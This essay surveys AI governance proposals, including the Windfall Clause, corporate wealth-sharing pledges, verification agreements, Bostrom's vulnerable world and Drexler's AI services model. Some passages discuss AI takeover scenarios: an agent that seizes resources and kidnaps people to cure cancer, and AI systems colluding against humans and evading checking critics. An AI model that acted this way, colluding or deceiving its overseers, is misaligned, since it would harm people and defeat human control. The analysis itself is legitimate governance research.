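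Perhaps the most serious difficulty for AI is that strict rules deter countries from joining, while rules that every country accepts tend to be weak. The countries that lead in AI are among the least willing to accept global limits on it. Cihon and colleagues mention that splitting a large agreement into smaller treaties might allow powerful states to join at least some of them.

Forum shopping means choosing whichever institution is likely to give the best result. A government can use it to move a problem to a body with no power. Campaigners can use it too. They took the issue of landmines out of a slow UN process and obtained a separate treaty banning the weapons.

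None of the organisations compared has a singleton's two powers, so the evidence is about much milder forms of central control. Cihon and colleagues also concede that the WTO's strength may simply reflect American support. In December 2019 the WTO's appeals body stopped functioning because the United States had blocked the appointment of new members, which could not happen to a true singleton, good or bad.

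Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body could be better than many separate ones, but a badly designed one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They expected fragmentation to continue and proposed watching how it developed before deciding whether to centralise. Researchers would survey experts and analyse official documents to see whether the separate bodies contradicted each other, worked together and dealt with neglected problems.

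The forecast was right. In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) found that governments had added AI to the work of existing organisations and created new forums alongside them. *Governance by Design* (2026) describes two of the results. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024, is binding, but only on states, and it leaves them to write the detailed laws. More than 50 countries participate in the Hiroshima AI Process, which is meant to make their national rules compatible.

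### The Windfall Clause

Unlike the work on international control, which concerns who should have power over a technology, the Windfall Clause deals only with who should benefit from it. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Windfall Clause*, Bostrom first proposed the idea and GovAI developed it. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) describes a contract in which an AI company promises to donate part of its profits if they ever exceed a set fraction of world output. Such a contract would be a practical way to meet the demand for universal benefit in the policy desiderata paper.

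The company would sign before it had a serious prospect of such profits, and would pay a "distributor", an organisation that spends the money for the common good. Linking the promise to world output keeps it from becoming trivial or excessive as the economy grows. O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the promise with a schedule that works like income tax brackets.

| Part of annual profits, as a share of world output | Share of that part to donate |
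|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

At the time, the oil company Saudi Aramco was the only firm with profits above the first threshold. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of world output.

In the report's main example, a company makes $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It would owe:

- nothing on the first $268 billion
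- 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, or $24.12 billion
- 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, or $464 billion

The total is $488.12 billion, just under 10% of the company's profits. Divided equally among the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018, it would give each about $64. The $40,000 basic income that Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn imagined would take 5% of a much larger world economy. Under this schedule, one company would have to earn about 16% of world output before it owed 5% of it.

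The history of the atomic bomb includes a small precedent for sharing profits. A mining company in the Belgian Congo made huge profits from uranium during the Second World War, and in 1946 it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor declined because accepting might have drawn attention to how much the company had made.

### Whether the promise would hold in court

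US company directors must act in the interests of the corporation, which seems to rule out giving away hundreds of billions of dollars. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, courts also expect donations to be "reasonable", and use the tax deduction limit of 10% of taxable income as a guide. Under the illustrative schedule, a company whose profits reached 10% of world output would owe about 18% of those profits.

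O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing. They compare the promise to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. Zuckerberg eventually gained more than $5.3 billion from them, but they were reasonable pay when the company was small and its future uncertain.

O'Keefe and colleagues estimate the cost for a company that, in 2019, has a 1% chance of reaching the $5 trillion profit in 2060 and would then owe $488 billion every year forever. Discounted at 10% a year, the expected cost is $649 million. The largest corporate donor of 2015, Gilead Sciences, gave $414 million in cash that year, measured in the same 2010 dollars. The $649 million figure comes from multiplying by 0.9 for each year of delay. The more usual method, dividing by 1.1, gives about $1.08 billion. A large company could still afford that,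 but if its chance of success were 10%, the cost would be ten times as high.

The argument therefore works only while enormous profits look unlikely, as O'Keefe and colleagues recognise when they warn that "the clock is ticking". A company that expects such profits has more to lose by signing, and its directors would find the promise harder to defend.

The low expected cost could also weaken the contract later. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a post by a law student, asks what an English court would do if a company broke its promise. If the court based damages on what the promise was worth at signing, a company that owed $488 billion a year might have to pay only a tiny fraction of that. The contract could specify how to calculate damages, but the student fears that a court would strike out such a term as a penalty.

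Companies might also try to avoid triggering the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues would count the profits of subsidiaries, so that a signatory could not hide money in them. They argue that selling the AI to a company outside the agreement would not help either, because the sale price would count as profit. This might not hold if the same investors owned both companies, since they might gain from a sale at an artificially low price. The distributor would then have to challenge the sale in court.

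A company with windfall profits would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world, and it could spend heavily on lawyers or put pressure on judges and legislators. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest choosing courts with a strong record of enforcement, making the company pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help it in a lawsuit. They accept that these measures might not be enough. The clause depends on a government stronger than the company, so it would be useless against a company with a decisive strategic advantage.

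### Incentives and control

Investors may prefer companies that have not signed the clause, which would put the more public-spirited companies at a disadvantage. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest paying the distributor in shares instead of cash, and letting the company offer new investors shares with a stronger claim on the profits. They admit that this needs careful economic analysis and that the clause may not be worth pursuing if it creates bad incentives.

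In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) studied the windfall clause using a formal model of competing AI companies. They found that companies rarely want to withdraw from the clause, even after learning each other's capabilities. This is encouraging because information about rivals can make a race more dangerous. However, the result depends on the companies believing that the clause is binding.

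The effect on a race also depends on who spends the money. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* raises the possibility that a chief executive would direct the donations personally. Someone who expects to do great good with the money may want even more to win. The 2020 report leaves the spending to the distributor but also suggests giving companies some influence over it to encourage them to sign.

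Taxation is the obvious alternative and has more democratic legitimacy. O'Keefe and colleagues would welcome a good tax, and suggest that a well-designed global one should replace the clause. They prefer the clause for now because it needs only a company's consent, and because national taxes mostly benefit the citizens of the country that collects them.

Sharing the profits would not share control of the AI, since even a distributor paid in stock would have no votes. The clause would therefore offer little protection against a dictatorship. O'Keefe and colleagues say that they leave the question of control to others.

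### What companies have promised

No leading AI company appears to have signed a Windfall Clause, not even OpenAI, which helped fund the 2020 report. OpenAI already capped investors' returns, at one hundred times the original investment for its first outside investors. It dropped the cap when it reorganised in 2025.

In October 2026 Anthropic made a promise with some of the same aims. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth*, report that the company would commit 5% of its shares to a new public benefit fund if its stockholders approved. The stake might grow later, so Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, describes 5% as a minimum.

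A fixed stake has value immediately, whereas the Windfall Clause requires no payment until profits are enormous. If a company paid out all its profits to shareholders, a 5% stake would bring in more than the illustrative clause until profits reached about 1.3% of world output, and less after that. On a profit of $5 trillion, the stake would yield $250 billion and the clause $488 billion.

The more important difference is who can enforce the promise. In the 2020 proposal, the distributor is a separate organisation that can sue. Anthropic's fund is part of the company, which has said little about whom the fund will support. OpenAI has also outlined plans to share its wealth, but Pollard and Grantham-Philips note that the companies have not decided how their schemes would work or who would choose the beneficiaries.

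Anthropic's founders have separately pledged 80% of their wealth, or about $112 billion. Canelakes (2026) explains in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that they can change their minds and that the value of the gift depends on the share price. Elon Musk has promised a share of SpaceX to every child in America, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). His promise would not help the girl in Azerbaijan from the desiderata paper, who bears the risks of AI as much as an American child does.

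In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) points out that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all say they exist to benefit humanity, and examines ways to hold them to it. A binding clause would be one way, but these companies now have much better prospects than in 2020. Anthropic's valuation was close to $1 trillion in 2026, so its directors could hardly treat very large profits as a remote possibility.

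### Joint projects and verified agreements since 2025

Recent proposals for international control try to avoid the problems that defeated the Baruch Plan in 1946. In *Cold War to Code War*, the campaign group ControlAI blames the plan's failure on countries' unwillingness to give up sovereignty, and argues that an AI agreement should make giving it up politically easier. The group is encouraged by the later SALT treaties, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited some of their nuclear weapons without handing them to anyone.

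Another approach is to let the leading country keep much of its power. In 2025 the philosopher Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar suggested that the designers of a joint AI project could learn from Intelsat, an international satellite organisation founded in 1964. Its members voted according to how much they had invested, which gave the United States a majority at first. Similar voting rules could make a joint project more attractive to the US government, and a small group of founders could agree faster than the whole UN. But the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and helped set up a rival network. If China did the same with AI, the project might worsen the race between the two blocs. Bostrom's recent proposal relies on widely owned private companies instead of a new international project.

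*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a government with a central project cooperate with other countries on verification technology, such as methods for proving that software works as specified. Everyone gains if these methods become standard, so even rivals have a reason to share them. The paper's main precedent is a 1988 experiment in which American and Soviet scientists jointly tested ways to measure underground nuclear explosions. A global network of more than 330 stations now monitors for such explosions.

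The precedent is encouraging because seismic instruments can detect a test without revealing how the bomb works, which eases the trade-off between transparency and security. But the process can be slow, as the experiment came 14 years after the treaty it was meant to support. A country also can't learn what software a rival is running from a proof that its own software is safe.

*Beyond Training* (2026) proposes dividing the work of controlling AI models in use, after training, between national and international bodies. Countries would cooperate on verification and on tracking cross-border use of models, which no single regulator can see. National authorities and markets would enforce the rules from day to day. No institution would have both of the powers that define a singleton, and a failure in one country would not necessarily cause failures elsewhere. A great power could still refuse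 to enforce the rules against its own companies.

*The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) draws a similar lesson from what followed the Baruch Plan. The UN commission closed in 1952. Five years later, governments created the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had much weaker powers but could take partial measures against the spread of nuclear weapons. The essay suggests that limited, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a monopoly.

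Large data centres may be the easiest part of AI to monitor. Outsiders can already estimate a site's computing power from satellite images, as Epoch AI did for Huawei's centre in Inner Mongolia. But they cannot tell from the images whether the chips are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions, so an agreement that limited training would still need inspectors on the ground or monitoring equipment that both sides trusted.

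## Two papers that disagree: Bostrom's vulnerable world and Drexler's AI services

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considered what it would take to survive a weapon that one person could build at home. Such a weapon would be much harder for inspectors to find than a large data centre. Bostrom concluded that general protection would require intensive surveillance and global governance strong enough to overrule any state. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology and a colleague of Bostrom's at FHI, took a different view in a book-length report published the same year. He argued that advanced AI need not be a single powerful agent, and that many different AI systems could help to keep the world safe.

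### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has invented one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it would be impossible to uninvent.

Bostrom's main example starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A nuclear bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had needed only a battery, some glass and a piece of metal. The US government could have banned nuclear physics, but students barred from the subject would have guessed why, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. It could have confiscated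 glass and batteries, but probably only after several cities had been destroyed, and some people would have hidden theirs.

According to the hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation Bostrom means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The condition has three features:

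- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability.

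| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Nuclear bombs made from household materials |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to cause mass destruction | A nuclear war that whoever strikes first can survive |
| 2b | A great many actors each do a little damage, and it adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real kind |
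| 0 | Everyone goes ahead with a technology that carries a hidden risk | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Types 2a and 2b are coordination failures, the danger that Bostrom emphasised in 2005. In a footnote he cites the 2013 race model and suggests that a race to superintelligence could be a case of type 2a. Type 1 is different because an agreement among states would not satisfy a person who wants to destroy a city. The 2019 argument for central control therefore covers more dangers than the original argument.

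Bostrom calls the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### Why Bostrom turns to policing and global governance

Bostrom considers two milder ways to protect a vulnerable world and thinks neither is enough. The first is to restrict technology. Stopping all invention would be unrealistic and, in his view, a catastrophe in itself. Governments and funders could still slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, an approach he calls "differential technological development". But if no adequate defence is possible, this only delays the danger.

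The other is to change people's motives. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce type 1 risk by only 5 or 10%. The reason is that nobody knows how many such people it would take for a new weapon to devastate civilisation. Suppose the number could be anything from one to a million, with each factor of ten equally likely. Halving the residual covers only 0.3 of a factor of ten (the logarithm of 2), so it would make the difference in

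0.3 ÷ 6 = 5% of cases.

That leaves policing and global governance. For type 1 vulnerabilities, states would have to catch people while they were still preparing an attack. Bostrom illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police.

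Bostrom writes that this would cost less than 1% of world output, at $140 a year for each person. The total for 7.6 billion people is about $1.06 trillion, which is 0.8% of 2017 output at purchasing power parity but 1.3% at market exchange rates. His claim therefore holds only on the first measure, though cost would not be the main obstacle on either.

Domestic surveillance does little about type 2a vulnerabilities, where states are the danger. It might even make wars worse, because states with tight control over their citizens have been better at conscription and propaganda. Bostrom's remedy is a global authority that can forbid destructive uses of a technology and inspect every country. It could also force a state to monitor its own citizens, even if the state refused because of a constitutional right to privacy.

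Such an authority would need less power than a singleton. It would have to settle disputes that could devastate civilisation, but it could leave taxation and most other matters to states. Bostrom adds that, for the hypothesis, a single superpower would be enough if it could impose a stabilization scheme on everyone else in an emergency. A superpower that strong could probably take control of taxation and territory too, so it might differ from a singleton only in choosing not to.

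Bostrom also gives an example of why the emergency measures in the desiderata paper might have to be in place early. A laboratory might publish a result, and the next week a blogger might explain how anyone could turn it into a weapon. The world would then have only hours or days to respond.

### Bostrom's warnings and Hanson's objection

Bostrom chose the Orwellian name "freedom tag" as a reminder of how a government could misuse the system. Surveillance could protect despots, and it could also let an intolerant majority hunt down people with unpopular beliefs. Even without such abuses, people who thought they were always being recorded might become bland and conventional. A world government would also raise a worry Bostrom had expressed in 2005, that too much would depend on a single institution.

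Keeping the system switched off until an emergency would not remove these risks, because a later government could switch it on. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests "structured transparency" as a partial safeguard. Several independent parties would have to consent before the system operates, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. He says the paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments. He would start with smaller steps, such as background checks in some biology laboratories and a few closely monitored companies that make DNA to order.

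Hanson (2018) responded to the idea in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, before the journal version came out. He doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warned against relying too heavily on governance. Bostrom's paper partly answers him by making the case for stronger policing and governance depend on how probable the hypothesis is. That is fair, but nobody knows this probability, or the probability that a tyrant would take over the system.

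Bostrom's definition of devastation strengthens Hanson's warning, because civilisation could recover from a disaster that killed 15% of the population but might never recover from a world government that surveillance had made permanent.

### Advanced AI as a set of services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) challenged the picture of AI behind much of the singleton argument. In Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the main danger is a single agent that improves itself, pursues broad goals and becomes too powerful for anyone to control. Drexler thought engineers could get the same abilities as such an agent from "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a limited task with limited time and resources.

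Drexler's standard example is translation. A superhuman translator might need to know chemistry, history and a lot about human psychology, but its job would still be to turn one text into another, and it would have no reason to acquire power. The collection of services is "comprehensive" because one of them is developing new services, so the collection can eventually do anything a general-purpose agent could.

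Drexler accepts that AI progress could become explosively fast. AI can automate the tasks of AI research, such as designing and testing algorithms, one at a time, with each improvement speeding up the next. This feedback involves the whole research process, so no individual system has to rewrite itself.

Large projects would also consist of many separate tasks. In a scenario from one discussion of AI safety, a superintelligent agent told to cure cancer steals resources and kidnaps people for experiments. Drexler replies that nobody needs to give such a job to one agent. Some systems could model cells and others could plan experiments or look for flaws in proposals, while people decided what to fund and which trials to allow.

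This weakens the idea of a takeover because a decisive advantage is relative. Bostrom had defined a "superpower" as an ability that substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation, so only one agent at a time can have a given superpower. Drexler points out that a system vastly more capable than anything today would still have no superpower if other systems were about as capable. By the time somebody built a dangerous agent, people could already have superintelligent services to detect and contain it.

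Drexler thinks that collusion among the defending systems against humans, which is a common worry, would be fragile. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that share a history and can observe one another's actions. Engineers could instead use many systems with different training and opposing tasks, and give them no memory of earlier cases. If one system proposes a plan and several others check it for mistakes, a single honest critic can expose a deception.

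Drexler also sees little pressure to hand strategic decisions to AI. Missile defence and financial trading may require machine speed, but a national strategy develops over years. An AI that could make excellent decisions could also offer people excellent options to choose from.

### Objections to the services model

Richard Ngo, who discussed the model with Drexler several times, called its ideas important in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) but was sceptical of many of its conclusions. One serious objection is that a company may prefer an agent it can tell to go and make money, with hardly any supervision, to a set of services that its staff must direct. Drexler answers that services could do the same useful work more safely. That may be true for the economy as a whole, but an individual owner might still gain from the less safe choice, and the race model shows how competition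 could make that choice common.

Drexler doesn't rule out a single winner either. He writes that a group whose private tools made its research much faster could gain a wide lead over its competitors. He also expects people to build general-purpose agents unless somebody actively prevents it.

Drexler's plan for dealing with such agents has much in common with Bostrom's. Superintelligent systems would simulate attacks and design defences in advance, with far more resources than any attacker. They would then maintain "effective, physically-oriented surveillance" of anyone who might be dangerous. Drexler hopes that good design would keep the intrusion mild, but he sets aside the political question of who would run the system. Whoever ran it could block threats to their own supremacy, one of the two powers that define a singleton.

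He does reject the idea of a well-intentioned AI agent in charge of the world. He argues that nobody could define human values in a way that everyone accepted, and that powerful states would probably attack before such an agent took control.

### Why abundance might favour cooperation

If many powers remain, they need a reason not to fight. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a 2018 talk in London, Drexler argued that AI could give them one by making everyone enormously richer. He assumed that the value of wealth grows with its logarithm, so each tenfold increase adds the same value.

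Suppose two countries each own half of the world's resources. They can split the growth from AI equally, or one of them can try to take 90% of the new total. The table compares 50% growth with growth by a factor of 1,000.

| | 50% growth | 1,000-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Each country's wealth after an equal split | 1.5 times today's | 1,000 times today's |
| Wealth of a country that takes 90% | 2.7 times | 1,800 times |
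| Wealth of the other country | 0.3 times | 200 times |
| Value of the equal split (logarithm) | 0.18 | 3.00 |
| Value of taking 90% (logarithm) | 0.43 | 3.26 |
| Chance of failure that makes the grab pointless | 59% | 8% |

The last row assumes that a failed grab leaves the country as rich as it is today. With modest growth, greed is the better choice unless it fails more than half the time. With 1,000-fold growth, an 8% chance of failure is enough to make an equal split better. A real war could do much more harm than the loss of that growth.

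The extra value of taking 90% is about 0.26 in both columns, so abundance doesn't reduce the gain from greed in this calculation, but it does increase what a greedy country could lose. In a 2024 essay, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler acknowledged that the logarithm alone does not make the gain smaller. He added that people starting from $100,000 would care more about doubling it than about getting $200 million instead of $100 million.

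The argument also requires leaders to foresee the whole expansion and treat it as one decision. If growth arrives in small steps, they face the situation in the first column each time. Abundance would not remove every motive for conflict either. The 2024 essay lists status, power over other people and security as remaining problems. A government that fears attack may want a larger army than its neighbour, however rich both become.

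### Where the two authors differ

| Question | Bostrom, 2019 | Drexler, 2018–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| What causes the danger? | Technology that makes destruction easy or tempting, in a world that cannot reliably stop it | People's use of powerful AI, including the creation of unsafe agents |
| Does the world need a single authority? | It needs strong global governance, which many states or one superpower could provide | AI development can be central or dispersed, and he leaves open who would run security |
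| What does AI change? | It makes mass surveillance affordable, and could be a black ball itself | It makes strong defence and great abundance possible |

Much of the disagreement is about whether defence can keep up with attack. Drexler expects defence to win if people prepare early and spend enough. His view resembles the later stage of Garfinkel and Dafoe's models, when extra investment favours the defender. Bostrom worries about technologies for which that stage never comes. A pathogen that anyone could make would be a hard case for Drexler too, because his security services would have to watch everyone.

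Drexler's technical account of AI is also compatible with more than one political order. Bullock (2025), in *Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence*, prefers an "open agency" type of AI to a unitary agent, but argues that a single global body should be its main controller.

Researchers in the governance programme knew both works. Bostrom and Drexler each thanked Dafoe, Ding, Flynn and Garfinkel, so the four had given comments or other help, but they may not have agreed with the arguments. The desiderata paper cites Bostrom's vulnerable world paper, and the "Paretotopia?" footnote in Dafoe's agenda probably comes from Drexler, who used the same word in his talk that year. In 2020 Dafoe also took seriously a future with many interacting AI systems.

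Bostrom and Drexler also share one practical idea, structured transparency. Drexler mentioned it in his 2018 talk and wrote an essay about it in 2024 for his newsletter, *AI Prospects*.

### What the rise of AI agents means for Drexler's picture

Four years after his report, Drexler wrote in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* that the report's general model fitted reality quite well, although language models had developed in ways he had not expected. Since then AI agents have become common. By late 2026 the best models can plan and finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and companies run them in large groups.

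This alone doesn't refute Drexler, whose services always included agents for limited tasks. Many of today's agents work that way and stop when the job is done. AI companies are also automating their own research piece by piece, as he predicted, and several of them have models of similar strength.

Other developments fit Drexler's account less well. He expected broad ability to come from combining many specialised systems, but single models now have much of that breadth. General-purpose agents have also arrived before the superintelligent security services that were supposed to contain them, so the attackers who used Claude in 2025 faced no such defences.

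A large team of agents may also be less diverse than it looks. If the agents are all copies of one model, they have the same training and probably the same blind spots, and Drexler said similarity is one of the conditions that make collusion easier. A developer could use a competitor's model as a critic, but would have to be willing to show it the work.

### Bostrom's 2025 proposal for widely owned companies

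Bostrom's most recent proposal relies much more on existing institutions. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggests letting one or more companies develop AGI under these conditions:

- People around the world can buy shares.
- Investors have some protection against governments seizing their property.
- The companies have stronger internal governance than usual.
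- A government sets rules for responsible development, or enters a partnership with the companies.
- Countries add international agreements as far as these are desirable and feasible.

Bostrom describes the model as "basically the status quo", or something the status quo imperfectly resembles, and says he does not hold it with great conviction. He still considers it more inclusive and practical than projects modelled on the Manhattan Project, the physics laboratory CERN or Intelsat, especially if AGI is close. According to *Open Global Investment Comparisons and Critique*, one advantage is that it uses property rights, which have a long record that a newly designed institution would lack.

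Foreign shareholders would have less reason to fear the company's success, which would lower enmity in the race model. In 2017, Bostrom had suggested cross-holdings of stock for a similar purpose. But people without savings could not buy shares, so the girl in Azerbaijan would benefit only if her government or someone else invested for her.

The proposal falls far short of a singleton, especially in versions with several companies. The companies would answer to a host government, most likely that of the United States, and could not stop a rival project in China. If there were only one company, a sudden jump in capability could still give it or its host government a decisive strategic advantage, and foreign shareholders would then have to trust the winner to honour their shares.

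Open investment would not stop someone from building a doomsday weapon at home. Preventing that would depend on the additional international agreements, and Bostrom doubted in 2019 that countries could negotiate such agreements in time.

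## Allan Dafoe's 2020 argument for a wider view of AI risk

Bostrom and Drexler disagreed about what advanced AI would look like, and in 2020 nobody could settle the question. Dafoe, who directed the governance programme, still had to decide what its researchers should study. In his essay "AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact", published that September, he recommended preparing for several kinds of AI future at once, including ones in which no machine ever seizes power. He wrote mainly for "longtermists", people who give great weight to the distant future, many of whom had come to the subject through the idea of superintelligence.

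### Three perspectives on advanced AI

Dafoe's "superintelligence perspective" is the view in Bostrom's 2014 book and centres on a single agent too powerful for anyone to control. If developers make such an agent safe, people must still decide who controls it and who shares in the wealth it creates, a problem Dafoe calls "constitution design". He thinks this perspective is most helpful if AI improves very quickly.

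Dafoe thinks the focus on superintelligence leaves a lot out. An uncontrolled superintelligence could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential, but so could other things. In the "AI ecology" perspective, many systems exist side by side, some like agents and others more like services or companies. Drexler's report is one example, and Hanson's book *The Age of Em* is another. In Hanson's book, machine minds displace humans from the economy without any single moment of takeover, then compete with each other until they live at subsistence.

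The remaining perspective treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like steam power or electricity. Even fairly ordinary AI could make surveillance cheaper, shift income away from workers and change the balance of power between countries. Dafoe says this is closest to how most economists and policy analysts see AI.

Some of these changes could lead to disaster indirectly. Suppose AI makes one country much stronger than its neighbour over ten years. The rising country may promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody can enforce that promise later, so the neighbour may prefer to fight now. Social media could do harm more slowly by making it harder for democracies to agree on facts and so to make sensible decisions about advanced AI.

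Dafoe calls such indirect causes "risk factors", a term he takes from the philosopher Toby Ord. He compares AI risk to cancer, where policies to reduce smoking can do more good than spending on chemotherapy. He wanted the field to become a "Metropolis" with close links to computer science, social science and policymaking, rather than an isolated "Island".

### Structural risk

Much of this argument rests on an idea that Zwetsloot and Dafoe set out in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). They observed that people usually divide AI risks into misuse, such as a criminal using a fake video, and accidents, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. Both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm. Structural risk arises earlier, when a technology changes the incentives and relations among people or states. If changing one person's behaviour wouldn't make the harm much less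 likely, the cause is probably structural. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the snow.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the outbreak of the First World War as a historical example. European armies relied on railways with interlocking timetables, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. A government that waited risked being caught unprepared, but one that mobilised as a precaution looked as if it was about to attack, which gave its neighbours a reason to mobilise too. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them, but they may have helped turn a crisis into a huge war. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still debate how much the railways mattered.

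Incentives can also cause what looks like an ordinary accident. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a person, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the project.

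Within a country, legislatures and courts can change such incentives. Rival states have no authority above them, so Zwetsloot and Dafoe propose shared norms and institutions. They cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol as evidence that rivals sometimes cooperate.

The term "structural" has a drawback, which the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out in the discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*. It suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault, whereas people readily blame Boeing for the 737 MAX "accidents". Many real disasters will be partly structural and partly somebody's fault. At Uber, for example, identifiable people chose to disable a brake, and the pressure on them does not remove their responsibility.

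### How research might affect decisions

Dafoe's essay also explains how research on such a broad subject could do good. Researchers build up "assets" that can later improve an important decision by a chief executive, general or head of state. These assets include written answers, but also expertise, contacts, credibility and well-trained advisers.

Under what Dafoe calls the "product model", nearly all the value of research is in the written answer. This fits COVID-19 vaccine research, where everyone knows what the product should do. For AI governance, he estimates that about 80% of the value lies elsewhere, mainly in building a field of competent people. For technical AI safety, he thinks written results account for a larger share, though still less than half. He does not show how he reached these estimates.

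Dafoe uses nuclear weapons to illustrate the limits of planning far ahead. In 1913 the novelist H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs, which helped Leo Szilard foresee the danger of an arms race. But the attempt at international control in 1945 and 1946 depended on details that nobody could have known decades earlier, such as the rules of the UN Security Council and the personalities of Truman and Stalin. Dafoe predicts that any blueprint for controlling AI written many years in advance will almost certainly fail. Trying to write one is still worthwhile because it prepares experts who can adapt when the time comes, provided that powerful people trust them enough to involve them in decisions.

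This gives someone who worries mainly about superintelligence a reason to support broad empirical work. If superintelligence arrives, governments and its developers will need advisers who understand the trade rules, armies and companies that exist at the time. The dispute over a joint slowdown in 2026, for instance, was partly about antitrust law, which a researcher who studied only how to control superintelligent agents would have had little reason to learn.

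Good papers still matter. Governments award research grants on merit even when they mainly want a supply of trained scientists, and Dafoe thinks AI governance should work in a similar way. Written answers also become more valuable as a problem becomes urgent, for example when somebody has to draft a new institution's constitution.

The theory is hard to test. If most of the value lies in preparing people for later decisions, a paper that changes nothing may still count as a success, and it may take years to tell whether the preparation was useful. There is some evidence that field-building spreads influence, though this doesn't show that the resulting advice is good. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a critical study of the neighbouring safety community, examines how that community spreads its ideas through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers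 and prize competitions. The Princeton CITP summary of related work by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues adds that members now work throughout industry, academia and policy organisations, which ensures that they keep a voice in debates about AI.

### The handbook chapter and great-power rivalry

In May 2022 Dafoe revised the framework for the opening chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, which Bullock, Chen and colleagues (2024) edited. He kept the general-purpose technology view but replaced the other two perspectives with broader historical categories.

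| Lens | Historical comparisons | What Dafoe expects from AI |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technology | Steam engines, electricity | Economic growth, with losses for some workers, firms and countries |
| Information technology | Printing press, telegraph | Large advantages for big firms, and changes in who can monitor whom |
| Intelligence technology | Bureaucracies, markets, military staffs | Problems of bias and control as people hand over decisions |

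The last lens makes superintelligence look less strange. People already depend on powerful organisations that may stop serving them, as when the energy company Enron misrepresented its finances to its investors. Dafoe sees controlling an advanced AI as a harder version of this old political problem, and expects the two problems to become entangled as companies and armies use AI.

Viewing AI as an information technology gives less certain predictions. The telegraph let governments supervise distant ambassadors and ship captains more closely, while encryption made some people harder to watch. Dafoe thought it was too early to say whether AI would strengthen or weaken the state.

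Dafoe is much more definite about rivalry between great powers, which he considers among the hardest things to govern. To show how risky a race could be, he uses a standard war of attrition model, in which two rivals keep raising the risk until one gives up. Under the usual assumptions, each accepts an average loss of a third of the prize's value. Suppose a leader values nuclear war at 0, the status quo at 1 and victory at 2. Winning would then gain as much as nuclear war would lose, so the average loss is equivalent to a 33% chance of nuclear war. Dafoe treats this as an upper limit, but since it is an average, some leaders would accept a higher risk.

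Real leaders might also do worse than the model predicts. They may not know how much risk a rival is taking, or each may believe that their own AI is safer and take more risks in response to the other's imagined recklessness. National pride can make it harder to back down.

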